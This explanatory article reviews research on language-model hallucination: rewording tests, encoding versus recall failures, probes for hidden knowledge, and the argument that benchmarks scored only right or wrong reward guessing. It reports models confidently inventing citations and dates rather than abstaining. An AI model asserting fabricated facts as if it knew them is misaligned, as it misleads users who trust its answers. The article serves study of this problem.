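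When r is 0.13, three paraphrases yield at least one right answer 34% of the time, ten do so 75% of the time, and thirty do so 98% of the time. Ten is therefore a compromise, and with that many, a question like this still has a one-in-four chance of looking persistent.

Given the same numbers, a recoverable label is of limited use to a user. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of ten replies is right, and if the correct reply turns up only once or twice, a majority vote will usually miss it.

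### Where the test came from

*How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea before chatbots, using BERT, an early model that fills in blanks. BERT's first choice to complete "DirectX is developed by" was Intel, but its first choice for "DirectX is created by" was Microsoft, which is correct. BERT got 31.1% of the answers right with one handwritten prompt for each type of fact, and 52.6% when a fact counted as known if any of about forty prompts produced the right answer. A single prompt therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model has stored.

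They also tried to improve the answers by combining predictions from many prompts, which got them to 39.6%. A user who can't recognise the right reply can't close the remaining gap. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later argued in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* that even a handful of paraphrases is too few, and built an algorithm that searches for the best prompt for each fact while trying to keep the meaning fixed.

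In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) first looked for facts that a model knew, and then tried to make it get them wrong. They asked three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma, Llama and Mistral) tens of thousands of trivia and search-engine questions. They collected six answers to each question, one by greedy decoding and five at a temperature of 0.5. They treated a fact as known to the model if all six answers were right, and as unknown if none was.

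They then asked the same model the known questions again, using four altered prompts. The mildest added only a request for truthful answers. In another, a persona such as a nervous grandmother asked for help. A third, full of typing errors, described a weak student called Bob who only needed to pass a test. The harshest put three questions with wrong answers before the real one.

The models now got some of the known facts wrong. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthfulness. Finally, the researchers added an instruction to be factual and precise whatever was wrong with the text, and counted how many errors it fixed. The ranges below cover all three models and both sets of questions.

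| Altered prompt | Errors on known facts | Of these, fixed by the instruction | Errors from ignorance fixed by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for truthful answers | 4–12% | 17–34% | 1.6–2.4% |
| Persona | 4–13% | 21–35% | 1.6–3.2% |
| Weak student, with typos | 4–14% | 17–28% | 0.8–2.4% |
| Planted wrong answers | 11–24% | 9–51% | 1.2–2.8% |

The often-quoted upper figure of 24% comes from prompts with planted wrong answers. Without planted answers, the models erred on 4% to 14% of the facts they had. Even these rates are notable, because nothing in a request for truthful answers should lead a model to give a wrong one.

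The 51% correction rate is less reliable. Simhi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a differently worded corrective instruction and describe the results as consistent. The contrast with ignorance remained, but Mistral's two highest correction rates fell from 49% and 51% to 18% and 16%. How well a corrective prompt works apparently also depends on its wording.

Simhi and colleagues also left out the roughly 5% of questions that a model answered correctly in some but not all of six attempts. They say the cause of an error is harder to establish for these questions. The exclusion makes their numbers difficult to compare with those of Kim and colleagues, whose typical recoverable question gets a right answer on only about one paraphrase in seven. A model could easily fail all six attempts at such a question, and Simhi and colleagues would then have classified the error as ignorance.

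Their results also show that each label applies to a particular model on a particular question. Among facts that two models both had, their errors overlapped little, scoring 0.1 to 0.36 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. A list of one model's recoverable errors is therefore of little use for another.

An investigator also can't skip the rewording and rely on how certain the model seems. The follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token. Depending on the model and the measure, the model was highly certain in 9% to 43% of its errors on known facts.

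### What Kim and colleagues found

Kim and colleagues found that most recent papers on hallucination didn't run this kind of test. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, confident or not.

About 15% of the papers passed the audit's earlier filters and concluded that the model needed outside knowledge. Most of those had never checked whether a different prompt would be enough. Of the 24 first authors the team also surveyed, 23 (95.8%) said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four (16.7%) said that they had done so in their own work. The survey is small, but the gap is too wide to be explained by a few unusual replies.

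Their own definitions start from a question Q, the original prompt c₀ and a finite set V(Q) of other test conditions. Each condition combines a paraphrase, an instruction and a decoding setting. Write r(c) for the model's response under condition c. If r(c₀) is wrong, the question gets exactly one of three labels:

- **Recoverable** (their "semantic illusion"): r(c) is correct for at least one c.
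- **Expressed uncertainty**: r(c) is correct for no c, and openly uncertain for at least one.
- **Persistent** (their "confabulation"): r(c) is wrong and confident for every c, including c₀.

"Confident" here means only that the response contains no open expression of doubt.

They applied these labels to two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions with short answers and no documents to consult. The full grid combined 30 paraphrases, three instructions to give only the answer, and five decoding settings, for 450 conditions per question.

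The team checked whether the paraphrases leaked hints by comparing the probability of the right answer given the paraphrase with its probability given the original question. The average difference was close to zero for both recoverable and unrecoverable questions.

The labels also stabilized reasonably quickly. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed with those based on all thirty at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough for comparing batches of errors, but it leaves some doubt about the label for any single question.

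The team then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the labelled questions. Seven of these rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty. Of the errors they flagged, they corrected about 30% of the recoverable ones and 4% of the persistent ones. They detected both types about equally well, missing 36% of the recoverable errors and 34% of the persistent ones.

Only methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of persistent errors, about 20%. Even these methods did better on recoverable errors, although in principle a model that lacks a fact should benefit most from being given it. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often didn't contain the missing fact.

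These percentages come from small models and trivia-style questions, so they would probably be different for a current frontier model, though the procedure carries over more easily.

### When the prompt allows "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues also labelled the same questions under a second scheme. It kept the three answer-only instructions and added a fourth, which asked for the most likely answer and told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The table shows how the labels changed, using ten paraphrases, and gives the correction rates of the seven uncertainty-based methods.

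| Label | Share of wrong answers, answer-only | Share with "I don't know" allowed | Flagged errors corrected, answer-only | Flagged errors corrected, "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 62% | 64% | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| Persistent | 36% | 4% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The extra sentence produced almost no additional right answers. The models had been giving confident wrong answers largely because every instruction required an answer and nothing else.

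Part of the drop comes from how the labels are defined. A question counts as persistent only if the model is confident under every condition, so a single "I don't know" removes it from that category, even if the model asserts the same falsehood under every other condition. The drop from 36% to 4% therefore doesn't mean that the models abstained on all those questions most of the time.

Both figures correctly measure these models' persistent errors on these questions. An investigator should run the test both ways and state which instructions were used, because under answer-only instructions an error may be labeled persistent only because the prompt left the model no room to express doubt.

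The errors the model still makes when given this permission are more concerning, because it was free not to assert them. They are also harder to catch. The uncertainty-based methods missed half of them, compared with about a third of the persistent errors under the stricter instructions.

Allowing "I don't know" is an obvious remedy for the rest, and it is easy to try. It replaces a wrong answer with no answer, which may be all that a pharmacist with a reference book at hand needs. But the table covers only questions that the models first got wrong, so it can't show how many right answers would also become "I don't know". Anyone adopting the remedy would want to measure that too.

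### Right answers that don't count

A failure is labeled recoverable after only one right answer, and a model can get one right by luck. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) tested models that could look up evidence, pairing each prompt with two hidden versions of the facts, one that made a given guess right and one that made it wrong. In 21 of 64 cases, the model gave a definite answer without the evidence for it. Ten of those answers were wrong and eleven were right by accident.

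Repeating the question makes luck more of a problem if one correct answer is enough to pass. Suppose a model picks at random among five options. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) puts its chance of being right ten times out of ten at one in ten million. Its chance of being right at least once is 89%. A model that repeats the same guess every time will do worse, but the test is clearly easy to pass by guessing.

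Open questions give some protection against lucky guesses because there are more ways to be wrong, but they often have fewer plausible answers than they seem to. In Jiang and colleagues' data, more than half of the answers about people's native language were "French", and always giving the most common answer for each type of fact would have scored 22%. A right answer on 13% of paraphrases is about what a model would get by guessing at random among eight candidates. Kim and colleagues' check for leaked hints doesn't rule out lucky guesses, because a model can guess correctly without a hint.

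It makes sense to record how often the right answer appears, as well as whether it does. It also helps to check how the model answers similar questions. If it answers "Pacific" for every ocean trench, a correct answer of "Pacific" is no evidence of recovery.

Rewording a question can also make a model get it wrong after answering the original correctly. Yu and colleagues trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep the meaning of a question but make other models get it wrong. They tested each target model on paraphrases of questions it had answered correctly in the original wording. Depending on the set of questions, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, got 5% to 10% of them wrong when given a single paraphrase. When given five paraphrases of each question, it got at least one wrong for 12% to 26% of the questions. Some small open models got at least one of the five wrong for more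 than 80% of the questions.

These paraphrases were designed to cause errors, so ordinary users would see lower error rates. Still, a wrong answer that rewording corrects and a right answer that rewording breaks may both come from the same sensitivity to wording. An investigator who rephrases only the questions the model got wrong will miss the fragile right answers.

### Is the result circular?

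If a persistent error is by definition one that no change of prompt corrects, we learn little from finding that a new prompt doesn't correct it. This objection has some force against the 2024 experiment. Simhi and colleagues classed a model as ignorant of a fact when a prompt failed six times to produce it, and the remedy they tried was another prompt. In the errors on known facts, the model had been right six times out of six and then went wrong under one particular prompt, so almost any further change would have brought back some of the right answers.

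Kim and colleagues reply that they used the paraphrases only for labelling. The 14 methods received only the original question, without the other wordings or the labels. The gap between recoverable and persistent errors also appeared in methods that don't reword the question, such as those that intervene in the model's internal activity while it generates an answer. Kim and colleagues conclude that the labels predict which interventions will succeed and don't merely restate a definition.

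This answers the crude version of the objection, but not a weaker one. The label and the correction rate both depend on how readily the model produces the right answer. If the model gives that answer under some wordings, a method that adds no facts has a better chance of correcting the error. Part of the gap is therefore to be expected, and it doesn't prove that the two kinds of error have separate causes.

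Evidence that doesn't come from prompting is more useful here. In their 2025 follow-up, Simhi and colleagues kept the prompt the same and shifted the model's internal activity in a direction calculated from the difference between its right and wrong answers. On the trivia questions, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, but only 5% to 7% of the errors from ignorance. In the 2024 study, the team had trained simple classifiers on internal activity to distinguish right answers, errors on known facts and errors from ignorance. The classifiers were right about half the time, and 60% to 70% of the time with planted wrong answers, compared with 33% by chance. The distinction can therefore be partly detected inside the model, but not reliably enough to replace the rewording test.

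A persistent label is also provisional. One right answer is enough to remove an error from the persistent class, so trying more wordings can only shrink the class. The measured share is therefore an upper bound on the share of facts that no wording would elicit. Even those facts may still be stored in the model. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model perfectly encodes an answer but is very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling.

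## Telling a fact that was never learned from one that is not recalled

If a model gets a fact wrong however the question is worded, it may never have stored the fact or it may be failing to recall it. Only a recall failure resembles a human lapse, so an investigator has to find out which occurred by testing for the fact in some way other than asking the question.

### Looking for the fact without asking for it

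Nitay Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion built such a test in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which they posted in February 2026 and presented at that year's ICML, a machine learning conference. The test uses only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose parameters outsiders can't inspect.

Developers very probably train their models on Wikipedia, so the test checks whether a model correctly continues a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the fact. Each fact links two things. The answer to a direct question is the one that comes later in the passage, and the answer to a reverse question is the one that comes first.

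One of the paper's examples is the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. The table shows this fact in each of the ten tasks, and most of the wordings are invented.

| Task | What the model sees | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | A passage about Oasis that stops at "played their first gig at" | The Boardwalk |
| Contextual question | The same passage, ending in a question about the venue | The Boardwalk |
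| Direct question, two wordings | "At which club did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Where was Oasis's first show?" | The Boardwalk |
| Reverse question, two wordings | "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" and a more casual version | Oasis |
| Multiple choice, four versions | Each of the four questions above with three plausible wrong options | The Boardwalk or Oasis |

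Other bands may have started at the same club, so the reverse question might need another detail. The benchmark adds one in such cases. For example, a question about which film premiered at a certain festival also includes the director's name.

The model attempts each task eight times at a temperature of 1, and a second model marks the answers. The grade for a task q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

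The formula leaves out partial answers and refusals. The two central definitions are:

- A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 on **at least one** of the completion and the contextual question, without thinking.
- A model *knows* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 on **all four** direct and reverse questions. The researchers check this once without thinking and once with it.

The multiple-choice tasks measure recognition and count towards neither definition.

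### What the models had stored

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts and collected about 4.5 million answers. They sorted each fact into one of five profiles. Here is the share of facts in each profile for three of the models.

| Profile | What it would mean for the Oasis fact | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | The model completes the passage and answers all four questions without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
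| Recall with thinking | It completes the passage but needs thinking to answer all four | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | It completes the passage but misses at least one question even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | It can't complete the passage and misses at least one question even with thinking | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | It can't complete the passage but answers all four after thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

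Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, which were frontier models when the paper appeared, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% to 34% (the paper's introduction says 25% to 33%). With thinking, they still failed to recall 11% to 12%. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. It recovered at most about 20% of the facts that were not encoded, so the encoding test predicts which errors thinking can fix.

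Larger models stored more facts but didn't recall all of them. From the 1-billion-parameter to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures were most common for rare facts and reversed questions. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking raised recall by about 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. A model that fails to recall an obscure fact may therefore still have encoded it, at least if the fact is in Wikipedia.

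Models' trouble with reversed questions has been known since 2023, when Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained models on invented celebrities for *The Reversal Curse*. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) recounts one of the training sentences, which said that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". Given only the description, the trained model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

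The effect is much milder in Calderon and colleagues' data, probably because real facts often appear in both orders in the training text. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Thinking reduced the gap from nine points to two. In multiple choice, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and fail only to recall it.

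Picking the right option shows that the fact is stored and usable, but it doesn't show that the model has learned a link from the Boardwalk back to Oasis. If the options include Oasis, the model can start from Oasis and get to the Boardwalk, the order it learned, and do the same for the other three bands.

The distinction matters for the remedy because developers can change how training links the two parts of a fact. Lv, Zhang and colleagues found in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, got about 80% on a reversed task where Llama got 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues train on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and report far better results on reversed questions.

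An investigator with a single wrong answer has reason to reword the question, even though wording made no significant difference in any of Calderon and colleagues' 104 comparisons. They compared overall pass rates, which stay about the same if a new wording turns some wrong answers right and about as many right answers wrong.

### What the definitions decide in advance

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four of the others. These rules would make more facts count as encoded than as known even if all six tasks were equally hard. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts would count as encoded and 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% as known, which is similar to the published result for frontier models.

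Results for the same fact are surely not independent, so the real distortion is smaller, but not negligible. In the published figures, GPT-5 fails to directly recall about 35% of the facts it encodes. Only 17% fail on the direct questions, so about half of the 35% comes from also requiring correct answers to the reverse questions. The lower figure is the right one for someone who only needs answers to direct questions, such as where Oasis first played.

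The 0.5 threshold matters less. It is harsh, since a fact that the model gets right in four of eight attempts counts as unknown, but Calderon and colleagues tried several other thresholds and their main conclusions held. Even at 0.99, the frontier models encoded nearly all of the facts.

A harder problem is that the passage may help the model guess. Passages average 116 words, and one about a young Manchester band narrows the venue to a handful of clubs. The benchmark's builders had a model select facts that the preceding text doesn't give away. Gemma 3 1B passed the encoding test on only 14% of facts, so the passages can't make most answers obvious. But a stronger model can combine the same hints with much more background knowledge. Running the completion task on articles about events after the model's training data ends would be a useful control, because any success there has to be guesswork.

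Finally, all the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour in training. The 95% to 98% figure is therefore weak evidence about a hospital's own protocols, or about a side effect described once in an old journal. When a model gets such material wrong, an encoding failure is a much more likely explanation.

### Is the answer on the tip of the tongue?

People in a tip-of-the-tongue state can often give the missing word's meaning or first letter, and often recall the word when they hear its first sound. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar cue on 16 open models by starting the answer with its correct first token and letting the model continue.

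On English questions whose answers were at least two tokens long, giving the model the first token of the correct answer fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy. In checks on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, while a generic opening phrase made no difference.

The cue can also reveal the answer to a model that never learned the fact. If the first token is "Board", a model that has never connected Oasis with the Boardwalk might still complete the name of a well-known Manchester club. To control for this, Sok and colleagues took questions where the model's likely first tokens didn't include the right one. They gave the model either the correct start or the start of another question's answer, matched for type (a person, a place and so on) and for the probability the model assigned it. Models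 continued the correct start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, against 50% by chance. So the cue does more than narrow the options, but the effect is too weak to show whether a model has learned a particular fact.

A person usually notices a lapse of this kind, and in a model there is at least a measurable sign of one. The model's probabilities are most spread out at the first token of the answer, and that spread predicts whether the answer will be wrong. The prediction scored between about 0.6 and 0.85 on the English questions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

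But the model answers anyway. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about as often when given a wrong start (78% of cases) as when given a correct one (74%), usually to something of the right type. It also tended to continue its own wrong start more confidently than the right one, so it could rarely find the right start without help. Calderon and colleagues report that partial answers and non-answers together made up less than 5% of responses.

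Both teams asked for short, direct answers. Their results show that models usually make up a missing fact under these prompts, but not that models are unable to notice it is missing. If a model has the Boardwalk stored but names another club, an investigator should record both a recall failure and a possible confabulation.

### Facts that only a probe can find

Some stored facts may not surface by any of these routes. *Inside-Out*, by a team that overlaps with Calderon's, looked for them in three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of about 1,700 questions, the team collected 1,000 sampled answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They then paired every correct answer with every incorrect one. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method put the correct answer higher:

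K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

If a probe of the model's internal activity gets a higher K than any score based on its output probabilities, the team says the model has hidden knowledge.

When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which form eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model's output probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of these pairs, and the probe did so in all eight. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

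Across the three models, the probe's K was on average 40% higher in relative terms than the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it.

A probe can do well even when little of a model's knowledge is hidden from its output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, judge whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered "yes" every time. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, but the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. The model was too inclined to say yes, and moving the cut-off on that difference raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

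This doesn't explain the result in *Inside-Out*, which compares answers to the same question and includes scores from the model's outputs. The other finding is more of a problem, because when models wrote free answers, Villuri and colleagues could predict correctness from ten visible features of the text at least as well as from a probe. A probe that scores "Volvo Buses" higher might be responding partly to what correct answers tend to look like. Without a control for this, a high probe score justifies looking further for the fact but doesn't prove that the model has it.

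### Why thinking helps with a fact that needs no working out

Thinking helps models recall facts such as where a band first played, which is odd because there is nothing to deduce. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why in *Thinking to Recall*, using models whose thinking they could switch on and off.

Part of the benefit of thinking comes from the extra computation. One experiment replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the uninformative sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Beyond a certain length, more filler lowered accuracy.

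The rest comes from related facts that the model recalls along the way. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the researchers gave it the related facts from its earlier thinking, minus any statement of the answer. For Oasis, thinking might start with the band's early days in Manchester and lead to the Boardwalk.

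The risk is that the model invents some of these related facts. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of the gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

Thinking can also produce a right answer by inference. A model might reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk hosted new Manchester bands, so the Boardwalk is a good guess. An investigator can check for this by running the question several times with thinking on and seeing whether the model settles on the answer. In the models trained to think, Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made correct answers more consistent, which suggests recall. When they only prompted the Gemma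 3 models to reason step by step, the models more often got the answer right at least once but were less consistent, which looks more like extra guessing.

### Which remedy follows

A developer can address an encoding failure by training on more text that contains the fact or by building a larger model. A user can do neither, but can paste a reliable source into the prompt. A source also helps with most recall failures, so a user who has one doesn't need to diagnose the failure first.

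If the model has stored the fact but doesn't recall it, the easiest thing to try is having it think before it answers. Even models that think by default may need prompting. Ma and Hewitt report in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) that these models don't reason as well as they can about remembered facts unless told to think step by step, and that further training can teach them to reason better about such facts.

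Post-training can also improve recall when the model answers without thinking first. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three small models for correct short answers and tested them on facts that were not in the training questions. Accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms. Whether training fixed an error depended on how often the model had produced the right answer beforehand. The trained model was right about 52% of the time when the answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 samples before training, but only 6% to 13% of the time when it had never appeared. The untrained model could usually produce the same facts within 256 attempts, so the training seems to have made stored answers easier to produce rather than added new ones. There was no meaningful gain on SimpleQA questions, which these models almost always got wrong, probably because they lacked most of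 the facts.

Training can also cause recall failures. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), training a model further on one specialised field cut its score on general trivia questions from 65% to 44%, while its scores on multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. The multiple-choice tests cover different facts from the trivia questions, so the comparison is rough. Even so, a hospital that trains a model on its own documents should check afterwards whether the model can still answer general questions it used to get right.

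None of these studies repeats Calderon and colleagues' benchmark. Sok's and Yang's teams found support for the same distinction using other methods and with no shared authors, but only in open models well behind the current frontier.

For the pharmacist with the invented citation, the test would use a review article that mentions the side effect, cut off just before it names who first described it. If the model fills in the right name in most of eight attempts, the name is probably stored, and it is worth asking again with thinking on. If the model fills in a different name each time, the reference is probably not stored, and the pharmacist needs a literature search.

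## Recognising an invented answer

The pharmacist's model could have answered "I don't know" when asked who first described the side effect. Instead it gave an author, a journal and page numbers. An investigator who finds a gap in what a model has stored therefore still has to work out whether a particular answer is a guess, and why the model guessed when it could have abstained.

### Three wrong birthdays

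In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and year, and all were wrong.

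The answers are specific and confident, and they change from one attempt to the next, like the pharmacist's citation. The prompt also allowed the model not to answer, which helped with the small models in the rewording tests but made no difference here.

### How true text leads to false statements

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training data were true. Their proof connects generating a statement with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid.

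Take a mixture of statements, half of them true ones from the training data and half plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can sort this mixture, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Count a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and as false otherwise. This sorting can go wrong in two ways. A false statement may get a high probability, in which case the model will sometimes generate it. Or a true statement may get a low probability. A well-calibrated model then gives about as much probability to low-rated statements in general, and nearly all of those are false. Either way, poor sorting leads to false output:

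err ≥ 2 · err(sort) − V/E − δ

Here err is the share of generated statements that are false, and err(sort) is the share of the mixture that the model sorts wrongly. V/E is the number of valid responses divided by the number of false ones. For a birthday this is 2/364, or about 0.005, because there are two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 false dates. δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and how often they occur in the training text. If a well-calibrated model sorts 10% of birthday statements wrongly, at least 19.5% of the birthdays it generates will be false.

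Failures are easy to sort by whether the correct answer follows a pattern. Spelling follows rules, so models rarely misspell words, even in new sentences. A person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so a model has to learn the date from its training data.

Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many birthdays a model has not read. The share of observations that occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a model that has just finished this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors fall mainly on birthdays that never appeared, and the ones that appeared once are used to estimate how many of those there are. The exact theorem subtracts a correction that shrinks as the data grow. For a well-calibrated model, the correction lowers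 the minimum error rate from 20% to about 18% with 100 million training examples, and to about 8% with one million.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues call errors on such one-off facts unavoidable, unlike errors on regularities such as grammar. They are unavoidable only for a model that has to reproduce the distribution of its training text. As the 2025 paper points out, a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and answers "I don't know" to everything else never makes such errors.

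The argument explains why a freshly trained model produces false birthdays, but it doesn't measure how many of a finished product's errors have this cause. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the paper, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk. The paper lists other causes, such as falsehoods in the training text and tasks that a model handles badly.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

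Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but an abstention may still score below a fair answer that contains invented details.

If a test marks answers only as right or wrong, a model that always guesses will outscore one that has the same knowledge but abstains when unsure. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore reward guessing, even if unintentionally. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

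Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities the model gave its answers matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good outputs, and less closely afterwards. This fits the idea that post-training can make a model overconfident, but doesn't show that right-or-wrong marking is the reason.

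OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, shows how much such marking can hide by comparing the results of two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

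### When an answer is worth giving

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the marking. They would give each question a confidence threshold t and instruct the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

The penalty follows from the threshold. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

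p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) turns the condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t.

At a threshold of t = 0.5, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.5/0.5 = 1 point. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it is worth giving. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the same answer has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would still be worth giving, with an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. The 2025 paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2 points, but that is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds. Ordinary right-or-wrong marking is the case t = 0, where wrong answers have no penalty and every guess is worth making.

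With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 SimpleQA questions and o4-mini would score −51. A penalty of just 0.05 points would be enough to put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. But with the 1-point penalty, both models would score lower than a model that always abstained, which would get zero. gpt-5-thinking-mini was right only 46% of the time when it answered, below the 50% needed to break even, so it should have abstained more often.

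The threshold has to suit the use. A wrong citation that wastes five minutes of the pharmacist's time justifies a lower threshold than a wrong dose does. One model can serve both purposes if it adjusts its behaviour to the threshold stated in its instructions. An investigator can check this by running the same questions at several thresholds. At t = 0.75, at least three quarters of the answers the model chooses to give should be right. Kalai and colleagues call this property behavioural calibration and leave open whether existing models have it.

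### Ten answers and one number

A user who has only the model's answers can still look for signs of guessing by asking repeatedly. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar turned this into a measurement, called semantic entropy, in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues extended it in 2024. The 2024 version works in three steps:

1. Put the same question to the model about ten times at a temperature of 1.
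2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" do. A second model can make this judgement.
3. Work out each group's share of the answers and compute the entropy, which is higher the more evenly the answers are spread over different meanings.

The simplest version of the formula needs no access to the model's probabilities:

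SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose the pharmacist asks ten times who first described the side effect. Five answers name one author, three name a second and two name a third. The entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

If all ten answers name the same author, however they phrase it, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. If each answer names a different author, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30, the highest possible for ten answers. If five answers name one author and the rest name others, a user who asks only once has a 50% chance of seeing the most common name and no sign that the model also gives other names.

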